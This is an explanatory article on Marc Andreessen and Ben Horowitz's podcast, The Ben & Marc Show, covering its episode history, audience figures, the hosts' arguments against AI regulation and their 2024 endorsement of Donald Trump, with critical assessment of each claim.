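# The Ben & Marc Show: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's podcast since 2023

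## What the show is and how it differs from the a16z Podcast

*The Ben & Marc Show* is an occasional video and audio podcast in which venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz talk about technology, business, culture and politics. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, publishes it. The show's feed held 31 episodes in June 2026. In the best-known episode, from July 2024, both men endorsed Donald Trump.

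Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.2 billion, according to The Free Press. Horowitz rose more slowly. Daniel Oppenheimer's *Ben Horowitz Is Boring* describes him in 1995 as a capable engineer in his late twenties, "not obviously headed for great things". The two worked together at Netscape and then at Loudcloud, which became Opsware, and in 2009 they started Andreessen Horowitz. Acquired's *Andreessen Horowitz Part I* (2021) covers this history at length. People in the industry call the firm a16z, for the sixteen letters between the "a" and the "z" in its name.

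A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies, hoping a few will grow enormously. a16z began with $300 million. In January 2026 it raised more than $15 billion, and by the end of August its fund for later-stage companies stood at $8.5 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026), a report on the trade site HedgeCo.Net. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* that the firm raised a separate $1.1 billion for AI hardware that month. The rules for AI and crypto that the hosts discuss can therefore affect the value of their own holdings.

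### How it began

The pair were already using the show's format in early 2021, when they hosted a live programme called "One on One with A and Z" on Clubhouse, an audio chat app, and answered questions that listeners sent in through Twitter. They took the idea partly from a 1980s newspaper column in which Andy Grove of Intel replied to readers. Andreessen Horowitz's main podcast then combined the first two sessions into *One on One with Marc and Ben*, an episode of almost three hours.

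Andreessen Horowitz's own episode list, *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, starts with a conversation about Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* and the history of communism, dated 2 August 2023. The conversation probably did not have the show's name at the time. Its description, in Horowitz and Andreessen's *Oppenheimer & the Catastrophe of Communism* (2023), mentions only "Marc and Ben". The show's name appears lower on the page, in a standard box that the site also puts on later episodes. The earliest dated use of the name is in the title of a YouTube video from 21 October 2023, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Ben & Marc Show* (2023), about Andreessen's newly published essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

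The audio feed opened two days later, according to *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Ben & Marc Show*, an episode list on the statistics site My Podcast Data. The Oppenheimer conversation went out first, now with the show's name in its description, and two more episodes followed the next day. The firm probably already had a few filmed conversations and made them into a series in October. October is therefore a safer launch date than August 2023, the date of the first conversation.

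### Thirty-one episodes

Five episodes came out in 2023, seventeen in 2024, eight in 2025 and one in January 2026. They total about 40 hours, with a median length of an hour and sixteen minutes, according to Play Podcasts' *The Ben & Marc Show*. Fifteen last between 60 and 90 minutes, eight are shorter and eight longer. The longest, on AI in Hollywood, lasts two and a quarter hours. Episodes have also become shorter, from an average of about 100 minutes for the first ten to about 70 for the last ten.

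Episodes never came out at a regular pace. Five appeared in the four weeks around the November 2024 presidential election, and then none for more than five months.

The firm's own list gives a different count because it has two errors. It includes one episode on universities twice, and it dates a conversation with Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter Not Boring, to 15 January 2025 instead of 2026. The later date fits Apple's listing for *The Ben & Marc Show*, which puts the episode at the top, above one from November 2025. It also fits the episode's description, which calls Erik Torenberg a general partner of the firm, a position he has held only since April 2025.

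Sorted by main subject, the episodes fall out as follows.

| Main subject | Episodes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Company building and venture capital | 8 | Startup questions (two episodes), Netscape, the founding of a16z, a live talk to the firm's investors, WeWork founder Adam Neumann, the firm's marketing, Packy McCormick |
| AI | 6 | Hollywood, a question session of December 2023, AI startups, AI in manufacturing, AI policy, music producer Rick Rubin on coding with AI |
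| Culture, health and media | 5 | *Oppenheimer*, the techno-optimist manifesto, Tony Robbins on longevity, the American Dream, the decline of the old media |
| Elections and policy | 4 | Technology policy, Trump against Biden, Trump's victory, policing in Las Vegas |
| Universities | 3 | A series in January and February 2024 |
| Defence and China | 3 | Drones and robotics, American factories, Silicon Valley's quarrel with the Pentagon |
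| Crypto | 2 | Chris Dixon's book *Read Write Own*, a chatbot whose fans launched a coin |

Some of these placings are judgement calls. The chatbot, Truth Terminal, could also go under AI. Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and an anonymous developer later created a coin around it that reached a value of $300 million. The word "AI" appears in the descriptions of 18 of the 31 episodes, many more than the AI row includes.

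Despite the show's political reputation, only four episodes in the table deal chiefly with AI regulation, elections or the government's treatment of technology companies, and all four date from April to November 2024. Five of the nine episodes released since then under the new format are about building companies, and most of those five are about a16z itself.

### From two hosts to three or more

Through November 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz usually appeared alone. Only three of the first 22 episodes had guests: Robbins, with the a16z partner Vijay Pande; Dixon, another a16z partner; and two senior officers of the Las Vegas police. Eleven of the 22 were based at least partly on listeners' questions, mostly sent through Twitter, later X. One of these, in December 2023, covered topics from how to approach an investor to whether AI could replace governments. The hosts last used the question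 format in May 2024, almost a year before they added a moderator.

That moderator was Torenberg. On 21 April 2025, Andreessen and Torenberg announced in *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (2025) that Torenberg was joining the firm as a general partner and that the firm was buying Turpentine, his network of technology podcasts. His job was to make investments and help lead the firm's media work. In the same conversation, Andreessen recalled that the founders had sometimes called a16z "a media company that monetizes via investing". Eight days later, Torenberg moderated his first episode, Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg's *How Andreessen Horowitz Disrupted VC & What's Coming Next* (2025).

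Every episode since has had at least three speakers, and the firm credits Torenberg on eight of the nine. The exception is a conversation with Margit Wennmachers about the marketing that made the firm famous. Outside guests also became common: Rubin, Neumann, McCormick, and the heads of the weapons maker Anduril and the manufacturing company Hadrian. Hadrian is one of the companies that both Torenberg and a16z had invested in.

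A moderator changes how a conversation runs but doesn't necessarily make it more adversarial. Torenberg is a partner in the firm whose founders he questions. Judging by the guest list and the descriptions, none of the guests came to argue against the hosts. Over 31 episodes, the hosts could develop their views at length with very little opposition.

### Beside the a16z Podcast

Andreessen Horowitz runs about a dozen podcasts. The largest is the a16z Podcast, now called The a16z Show, which is easy to confuse with The Ben & Marc Show because both feature the founders. The firm's *a16z Podcast Network* describes the main podcast as a place for the most important ideas in technology "with the people building it", while The Ben & Marc Show covers "everything from policy to business to culture".

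The two shows differ most in how often they release episodes. The podcast app Metacast numbered an episode of Andreessen Horowitz's main podcast, *The a16z Show*, 1,132 on 25 June 2026. By a count from the firm's full list, that podcast released 29 episodes in October 2026 alone, while The Ben & Marc Show took two and a half years to release 31.

The main podcast has no fixed pair of hosts. Sonal Chokshi and then Steph Smith hosted many of its earlier episodes, and lately the hosts have been Torenberg, Theo Jaffee, Sofia Puccini and a rotating set of the firm's partners. In a typical episode, a host interviews someone about the business or field they work in. That October the guests included the chief executive of Amazon, cryptographers discussing whether AI can break codes, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about advanced AI. The main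 podcast has also held debates, one on tariffs in August 2025 and one on the pace of AI in April 2026.

The Ben & Marc Show is looser than the a16z Podcast. Its first episode came with a reading list on communism and the Second World War, and an episode on running a startup digresses into the benefits of nicotine and Ozempic. The show is also more personal, with the founders giving their own opinions on subjects in which neither has special expertise, such as universities. The notes to most episodes attribute the views to "individual personnel" and not to a16z, which is odd for a show hosted by the firm's founders.

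The two shows can't be cleanly compared because Andreessen Horowitz ran many of the same conversations on both feeds. At least twelve of the 31 episodes also appear in the main podcast's list, some under new titles. The manifesto conversation ran on the main feed on 25 October 2023 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, with links at the top of the listing inviting listeners to subscribe to *The Ben & Marc Show*. It ran there again on 1 January 2026. The live talk to investors appeared on the main feed as *The Evolution of the Firm with Ben and Marc*.

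The overlap is incomplete, however. The main podcast carried the founders' first long discussion of technology policy, in April 2024, but its episode list has no entry for the Trump endorsement that July or for any of the five episodes around the November election, including the one on AI policy. The firm may have wanted to keep partisan material off its main feed, or it may have had enough else to run there. Someone who followed only the a16z Podcast would have missed the founders' most political episodes of 2024.

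### How many people listen

Nobody outside the firm can say. The public figures are scattered, and they measure different things.

- **Ratings.** In May 2026 the show had an average of 4.2 out of 5 on Apple Podcasts, from 132 ratings.
- **Views.** The YouTube video of the endorsement episode, The Ben & Marc Show (2024), had 156,801 views when the site Fintech Weekly copied the page. The count has no date but is from August 2025 at the latest.
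- **Chart places.** My Podcast Data's page *The Ben & Marc Show* puts it 37th among technology podcasts on Spotify in the United States on 18 June 2025, six days after the Neumann episode. Within a week it had slipped to 50th. On Apple's American chart it stood 74th on 28 July 2025.

Chart positions rank podcasts but don't measure how many people listen to them. The view count is from the show's most newsworthy episode, so it is a poor estimate of how many views an ordinary episode gets.

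Andreessen Horowitz's own *What Is New Media in 2026* (June 2026) gives a larger but vaguer figure of a million downloads a month for "the podcast." That presumably means the main a16z Podcast, and the firm gives no separate number for The Ben & Marc Show. Even a separate number would be too low, because it would leave out people who heard the same conversations on the main feed. None of these figures include information about who the listeners are, so any claim that the two podcasts reach different kinds of people would be a guess.

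### After January 2026

The McCormick episode of 15 January 2026 is the latest. Play Podcasts last checked the feed in June 2026, five months later, and found nothing newer. The firm does not appear to have announced an end to the show, and still listed it on its podcast page that month.

The founders still talk to each other publicly on The a16z Show, including in three episodes that would have fitted The Ben & Marc Show a year earlier. On 27 February 2026 they joined Torenberg for Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z's New Media Playbook* (2026), about how companies should communicate now that individuals matter more than corporate brands. Andreessen Horowitz's *The New Rules of Media* followed on 19 June, recorded before a live audience with Torenberg and their colleague Gaby Goldberg. The title of a 22 October episode, about the ideas the firm wants to fund, names both founders and Dixon.

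The move had started before the last episode. In the autumn of 2025, the main podcast ran two joint conversations that did not appear on the Ben & Marc feed, one on the future of AI and one with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto. In July 2026 it also reran the Rubin and Neumann episodes. The firm has put effort into a newer outlet, Monitoring the Situation, an always-on network on X that Andreessen discussed in April 2026 in Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen* (2026).

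## The case against regulating AI development

The hosts' case against AI regulation starts from the claim that slowing AI "will cost lives". Andreessen makes this claim in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the essay behind one of the show's first episodes, and calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. In a passage TechRadar reprints, he lists causes of death he says AI could fix, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire".

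Fortune (2023) immediately objected that hardly anyone was asking to slow AI in science or medicine, and that AI might also end lives. The second objection is more serious, because a delay causes a net loss of life only if AI saves more people than it kills, and the two sides disagree about whether it will.

In Andreessen Horowitz's October 2023 episode about the essay, Andreessen argues against regulating AI by comparing it to nuclear power. He calls the effective ban on civilian reactors in the 1970s and 1980s the biggest policy mistake of his lifetime, because fossil fuels took their place. He says regulators make such mistakes because the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets little glory for a new reactor and a horrible life after an accident, so refusing is always safer for that official.

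The hosts exaggerate when they say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new plants in 40 years. It licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2012, and one entered commercial service three months before the episode. Andreessen's point about incentives is stronger than this example, but it leaves out the developer, who profits from releasing a product and may not pay for all the harm it does.

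### Little Tech and regulatory capture

By April 2024 the hosts were talking more about market power. In *Politics & the Future of Tech*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed why Big Tech's political interests conflict with a good future for technology and why AI should be decentralised. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published that July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined Little Tech as "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". They describe regulatory capture as "a wall of laws and regulations" that protects established companies and that startups cannot get over.

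The manifesto episode uses economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain how regulatory barriers arise. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the same bans. Horowitz applies the idea to the banking crisis, arguing that rules meant to reduce reliance on giant banks left those banks bigger. Andreessen adds that big companies always present the rules they ask for as protection for ordinary people, never as a benefit to themselves.

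The hosts never set out their case on AI as a formal argument, but across four episodes and the essays around them it comes to this:

1. Rules on building AI models impose costs that only large firms can bear.
2. Large firms that ask for such rules gain from them, because the rules keep competitors out.
3. Harm comes from how people use AI, and the law can reach harmful uses.
4. Open-weight models keep the market competitive.
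5. Governments should therefore regulate the uses of AI and leave development alone.

The firm still held that view a year later. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), by a16z's heads of AI policy and government affairs, argued that rules should cover harmful use and not model development.

### How well the premises hold

Much of the work of complying with a rule is the same for companies of any size, so a $1 million safety assessment that is trivial for Google could use up a young startup's budget. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, and they have. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hosts can reply that legislators may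 later lower these thresholds, and that startups hope to outgrow them. Those are reasons to watch the thresholds, but they make a weaker objection than the claim that only giant companies can comply.

The best evidence for the hosts' view of who gains from regulation is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Writing as a16z's chief legal officer in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, Ramaswamy more broadly accused Big Tech of seeking rules that would restrict open-source development. Asked about such accusations in December 2024, Altman said he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

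SB 1047 fits the theory badly. If rules on development protect large developers, those developers should have welcomed the bill, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The hosts could say that big companies want federal rules they can help write and dislike state laws that expose them to lawsuits. That may be true, but if both support and opposition count as signs of capture, companies' lobbying can't be used to test the theory. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic rejected the accusation.

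Even if a company were proven to support a rule out of self-interest, the rule could still be good. Aircraft certification, for example, protects Boeing from new competitors but also helps prevent crashes.

In the July 2024 episode, Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. He said governments should wait until "things start happening that do need regulation". The comparison is awkward for him because, since the 1960s, the United States has set safety standards for how manufacturers build cars as well as rules for how people drive them. Horowitz could fairly answer that those standards came decades after the car and in response to deaths, as he recommends for AI.

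Waiting works less well when nobody can undo a release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. An American rule on development would not bind GLM's Chinese maker. Hacking is already a crime, as the hosts would point out, but prosecutors can enforce that law only if they find the hacker.

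At a Fortune event in December 2024, the a16z partner Martin Casado said new kinds of rules for AI might be worth having, but called them a departure from "30 to 40 years of policy". Fortune (2024) reported that the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song agreed that many proposals were rushed. Song wanted more openness about how companies design and develop models, and better monitoring after release. Her position is hard to place in the hosts' scheme, because a transparency requirement regulates development but is far less burdensome than a licence.

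In the manifesto episode, Horowitz says the answer to monopoly is to let newcomers and open-source AI compete. He says Google invented much of the technology behind modern AI but was half asleep when OpenAI released its chatbot. This is the strongest part of the argument, because a startup that can download a good model doesn't have to pay to train one. But someone still has to pay for the training, and Andreessen says in the same episode that universities can no longer afford to build modern AI. Cost is therefore also a barrier to entry, and perhaps a higher one than regulation.

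Together, these premises support a weaker conclusion than the one the hosts draw. If compliance costs are the problem, exempting small developers solves most of it. The case against imposing any duty on the largest developers also depends on the claim that laws on how AI is used are enough, which is weakest for open-weight models.

### The "OPEC of AI"

The hosts' main example of a bad rule was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In the endorsement episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), Andreessen warned that the government would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI". OPEC is the group of oil-exporting countries that agree on how much to produce. Fortune reported on 17 July 2024 that he also wondered whether officials were deliberately setting up a cartel.

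The order did much less than that. It required a company to tell the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations). The company had to describe its security measures, say who held the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order didn't require a licence or give any official the power to block a release.

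An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. A startup training a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore need roughly 700,000 chip-hours, or a month on a thousand chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, training would cost about $1.7 million.

The reporting threshold was a hundred times higher. At the same prices, a company would have had to spend about $170 million on a single training run before it had to report to the government. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of that summer, was below the threshold, at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

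Three points support the hosts' position. The order let the Commerce Department change the threshold without going back to Congress. The startup in the example would reach the original threshold in a little over three years if it quadrupled the size of its training runs every year. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the startup's training run would have been ten times that size if it were modelling proteins.

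They could also say that requirements to report tend to become requirements to get permission. Their best evidence comes from President Trump, whom they endorsed. His June 2026 order on testing AI models disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes. But within weeks Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order worked as a licensing system in practice.

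The 2023 order was a disclosure rule for a handful of very rich companies, and none of this means it created a cartel. Trump revoked it in January 2025, before anyone could learn whether it would become stricter.

### The classified mathematics story

In the July 2024 episode, Andreessen said he and Horowitz had warned the White House that regulating AI as a technology could mean banning kinds of mathematics. According to him, officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do so again, saying "we will classify any area of math" that leads in a bad direction. Andreessen called this a verbatim quotation and said he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that AI models run on, becoming a state secret.

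Few people outside the industry noticed until Andreessen described the Biden administration's plans for AI on Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024. A short clip spread on X, and Power Line (2024), a conservative blog, brought it to readers beyond Rogan's audience. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that in December he told the journalist Bari Weiss about "absolutely horrifying" meetings in May 2024.

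The story came up again in February 2026, when an interviewer for AWG (2026) asked Horowitz about it in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. Two weeks later Sacks replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's account and used it to attack Anthropic for hiring former Biden staff. That post drew nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

Andreessen and Horowitz are the only known sources for the mathematics remark. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a passage from the July episode in which Horowitz listed officials he and Andreessen had met, including the chief of staff Jeff Zients, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Neither host has attributed the remark to any of them, and no recording or notes have come out. The officials do not seem to have responded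 publicly.

Altman has disputed a related claim that Andreessen made to Weiss, that the administration wanted only two or three AI companies to survive. According to TechCrunch, Altman said he had been in meetings with officials and other companies and had heard nothing of the kind. He was presumably in different meetings, so this weakens Andreessen's account of the policy but does not show that nobody made the remark about mathematics.

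The comparison with physics is partly right. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, but universities went on teaching nuclear physics and publishing research. Mathematics would be even harder to hide, since undergraduates everywhere learn linear algebra. An official may well have boasted about what the government could do, but the 2023 order, the administration's main policy on AI, did not classify any mathematics.

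### Microsoft, superintelligence and a chatbot

On 5 November 2024, US election day, the hosts released a full episode on AI policy. According to The Ben & Marc Show's *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, it followed a joint statement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. In the statement, they asked governments to aim AI rules at people who misuse the technology and to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs. They also defended startups' freedom to choose open-source models.

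Microsoft was an odd partner for the hosts, who champion Little Tech. It was OpenAI's largest backer, and in 2023 Smith had proposed licences for the most powerful models. The hosts could take the statement as a sign that Microsoft had changed its position. But it also shows that a giant company can see an advantage in lighter rules, which makes it harder to argue that Big Tech wants regulation and startups oppose it.

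According to the episode's notes, the hosts mentioned Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of machines far more capable than people. One of the two reasons they had already given for doubting such fears came in the manifesto episode, where Andreessen argued that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. His example was Thomas Edison, who supposedly expected people to use the phonograph for sermons, but the list of uses Edison published in 1878 included music. Andreessen's broader point is fair, but it also means that investors can't promise a new technology will be safe.

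In July 2024, Horowitz argued that nobody had built anything "on the way to sentience", so worrying about it would only deprive children of AI tutors. Bostrom's argument concerns a system that pursues a goal very capably and that its owners can't stop, whether or not it is sentient. Their main disagreement is about timing. Horowitz expects problems to appear while there is still time to regulate them, while Bostrom worries that the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from.

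Two weeks earlier the hosts had spent an episode on Truth Terminal, the chatbot whose fans launched a cryptocurrency. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had built it on one of Meta's open-weight models, and the policy episode's notes link to an interview with him. The bot is a good example of what cheap, open experiments can produce. It is also a hard case for a law that regulates how AI is used, because Ayrey made the bot, a stranger made the coin, and it isn't obvious who should answer to buyers who lost money.

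### What the hosts stand to gain

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot company Character.AI, as TechCrunch noted when it covered the Weiss interview. It also holds a stake in OpenAI, according to Techdirt. Mistral and the firm's many small startups benefit from light rules and open weights, while companies like OpenAI and xAI should, on the hosts' theory, profit from regulatory barriers.

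Andreessen's seat on Meta's board, which he has held since 2008, is more awkward. Meta is a Big Tech company, and in 2024 it was the leading American publisher of open-weight models, so a campaign against restricting those models served Meta as well as startups.

None of this refutes the hosts' argument. But they ask listeners to be suspicious when a company seeks rules that would enrich it, and the same suspicion should apply to investors who oppose rules. Readers can check the hosts' claims about costs and competition independently, but they have to take the hosts' word for the mathematics story.

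### The argument in 2026

Since the show went quiet, the founders' arguments about AI regulation have mostly concerned open models. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a July 2026 episode of the firm's main podcast, covered a growing push to restrict these models. In it, Horowitz called open source critical for security, innovation and competition. An industry letter published two days earlier as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made a similar case. Microsoft (2026) also published the letter, so the alliance of November 2024 has lasted.

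The firm now bases its case more on rivalry with China. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that developers everywhere will build on open models because they are cheap and easy to modify, and that whoever supplies them will supply the world's AI infrastructure. Andreessen has been less direct. In June he posted a satirical piece that argued for and against AI regulation without reaching a single conclusion, according to Coinlive, a crypto news site. He now also sits on the president's council of science advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

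The measured gap between the best open and closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index. *How far behind are open models?*, another 2026 analysis, used 17 benchmarks and estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can tune their models to public test questions.

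Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that whether open models keep up will depend more on money than on technical ability. The hosts' claim about competition has held so far, because a startup can download a model less than a year behind the best. Anyone else can download it too, so governments have less than a year to prepare for whatever the leading models can do.

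## The 2024 endorsement of Donald Trump and its reasons

In July 2024, the hosts gave AI policy, crypto and tax as their three reasons for backing Donald Trump for president. Andreessen said tax was the deciding one for him.

### The episode

Andreessen and Horowitz released their endorsement on 16 July 2024, three days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. The audio version, titled "The Little Tech Agenda: Biden vs. Trump" in the podcast feed, lasts an hour and 25 minutes, and the video is a few minutes longer. According to Fortune, they made the episode to explain their choice to partners, friends and family. Horowitz apologised to his mother, whom he expected to be angry.

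*Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that both men described themselves as long-time Democrats and that Andreessen had already spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June. The two planned to give their own money, not the firm's. According to The Free Press, Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums.

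SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024) quotes a late 2023 post in which Horowitz wrote, "We are non-partisan, one-issue voters". He said they would support any candidate who favoured an optimistic future built on technology and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". In the episode, he said he was no expert on the rest of government and was choosing a candidate based on technology alone.

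About ten days before the recording, the hosts had spent three hours at dinner with Trump at Bedminster, his golf club in New Jersey. They also knew his family, and Horowitz said Trump's daughter Ivanka and her children had just been at his house. They had met several of Biden's senior officials, but not Biden himself. "We attempted and failed," Horowitz said, in a passage that Techdirt quotes. He had also asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and had even tried through a man who once shared an office with Gensler at MIT.

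Andreessen and Horowitz spend most of the episode arguing against Biden. In the chapter list published with the video (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), AI takes up about twenty minutes, crypto fifteen and tax thirteen. The three chapters named for Trump's policies total four and a half minutes.

### The tax on unrealised gains

The United States normally taxes a gain only when the owner sells. If the owner dies first, nobody may ever pay income tax on it. In March 2024, Biden's Treasury proposed in its *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* that people worth more than $100 million pay tax of at least 25% of their total income, including unrealised gains (increases in the value of things they had not sold). The US government estimated that this would raise $503 billion over ten years.

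Andreessen argued that taxing unrealized gains would destroy startups. A founder's wealth is mostly shares in one company, which have no ready market. A funding round can raise the paper value of those shares above $100 million without giving the founder any cash, so the founder would have to keep selling shares to pay the tax. Andreessen argued that anyone talented would take a well-paid job at Google instead. With no startups to fund, he said, "venture capital just ends". Horowitz added that the lost tax revenue would turn America into Argentina.

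To address the cash problem, the proposal treated people as "illiquid" if tradeable assets made up less than 20% of their wealth, and let them leave their other assets out of the calculation. In exchange, they would pay an extra charge of up to 10% of the gain when they sold those assets.

Suppose a founder owns shares worth $300 million, which cost almost nothing, and has few other assets. The federal tax would come to roughly this:

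| Rules | Tax before selling | Tax on selling for $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law (23.8%) | None | $71 million |
| Minimum tax, with the illiquid option | None | Up to $101 million |
| The same, with the higher capital gains rates Biden also proposed (44.6%) | None | Up to $164 million |

A founder who turned down the option would owe $75 million, and could spread it over nine annual payments of about $8.3 million. The payments would count towards the tax on a later sale. The 25% tax would apply to the same gain only once, though some reports of the plan implied it would apply every year. The tax would also phase in, so someone worth $120 million would owe at most $10 million.

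Andreessen was therefore wrong that the plan would force founders to sell, but right that it would reduce the financial reward for success, and by a lot if Congress had passed all of Biden's tax proposals. Even then, the founder in the example would keep at least $136 million, which would be hard to earn as a Google employee. His claim about venture capital is even weaker, because much of the money in venture funds comes from pension funds and university endowments, which generally pay no tax on their gains.

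Elizabeth Lopatto saw another motive in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a July 2024 article for The Verge. She wrote that a16z was known for generous valuations. Under the proposed tax, the Treasury would generally have valued a startup at the price of its latest funding round, so a founder who turned down the illiquid option would have owed more tax if that price was generous.

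The hosts' better argument was that politicians would later lower the threshold and raise the rate. One precedent is the minimum tax that Congress created in 1969 after learning that 155 high earners had paid no income tax. By 2017 its successor reached about five million households. But Horowitz also conceded that the 2024 proposal, which was Andreessen's final straw, "probably won't get all the way through the system".

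### Crypto and the SEC

Horowitz called crypto "probably the most emotional topic". The SEC regulates securities, such as shares and bonds, and for years nobody could say with confidence which crypto tokens counted as securities. The hosts complained that the SEC under Gensler sued companies one at a time instead of writing rules they could follow. Andreessen called this "a brutal assault on a nascent industry". They also objected to Biden's veto of a measure, supported by leading Senate Democrats, that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto.

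They had a point about the missing rules. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained why it refused a request to write them from Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange.

The hosts left out why regulators had become so suspicious. Fortune pointed to the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, which exposed a huge fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It also blamed venture capitalists for the run on Silicon Valley Bank four months later, though the run had more to do with the bank's losses on bonds than with crypto. The hosts could reply that FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, and that clear American rules would have kept more customers at home. That is a reasonable argument for better rules, but by making it they would concede that the industry needed policing.

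They also left out Trump's record. Lopatto noted that the SEC's long case against the crypto company Ripple began under Trump, who in 2021 had called Bitcoin "a scam against the dollar". His administration had also given the public 15 days to comment on a new crypto rule, over Christmas and New Year. The hosts were relying on Trump's new promises, and they had a financial stake in them, since a16z had started a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022.

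### What Trump had promised on AI

Andreessen read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". He said he and Horowitz had gone over this with Trump at dinner and "confirmed" it. Horowitz added that Trump found AI very scary but thought America had to win because otherwise China would.

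Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, says Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner. This is possible, because the party published the platform on 8 July and the dinner probably took place a few days earlier. In the lines Masnick quotes, however, Andreessen claims only to have confirmed the policy. Either way, the promise covered only one order, and Trump's remark that AI was scary left him plenty of room to regulate it later.

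### Policy or access

Andreessen admitted in the episode that their reasons had nothing to do with "the big issues that people care about". Lopatto found this damning because, in her view, nobody can fund only a candidate's technology policy, so the hosts were also paying for mass deportations and restrictions on abortion. The one-issue rule explains how the hosts chose, but it doesn't really answer her question of whether anyone should choose that way.

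Her point about immigration holds even by the hosts' own rule. Startups depend on foreign engineers, many of them on H-1B visas for skilled workers. Under Trump the government refused almost 25% of H-1B applications in the 2018 fiscal year, up from about 13% the year before, and by 2022 the rate had dropped to 2%. The hosts mentioned immigration only because Trump was turning to look at a chart about it when the gunman fired. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications. A fixed fee hurts a startup far more than it hurts Google, and the hosts make the same complaint about AI rules.

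She also accused Andreessen of inconsistency on Big Tech, because he complained about its power but objected when regulators stopped it from buying startups. Investors need a way to cash out, and many put the proceeds into new companies, but each sale to a large tech company also removes a possible competitor.

Masnick argues that personal feelings, not policy, drove the endorsement. He says the hosts felt insulted when Biden and Gensler would not meet them, and flattered when Trump gave them dinner. He also cites an interview with Jason Calacanis, an investor in the same circles, as support. The hosts do spend a surprising amount of a policy discussion complaining about refused meetings.

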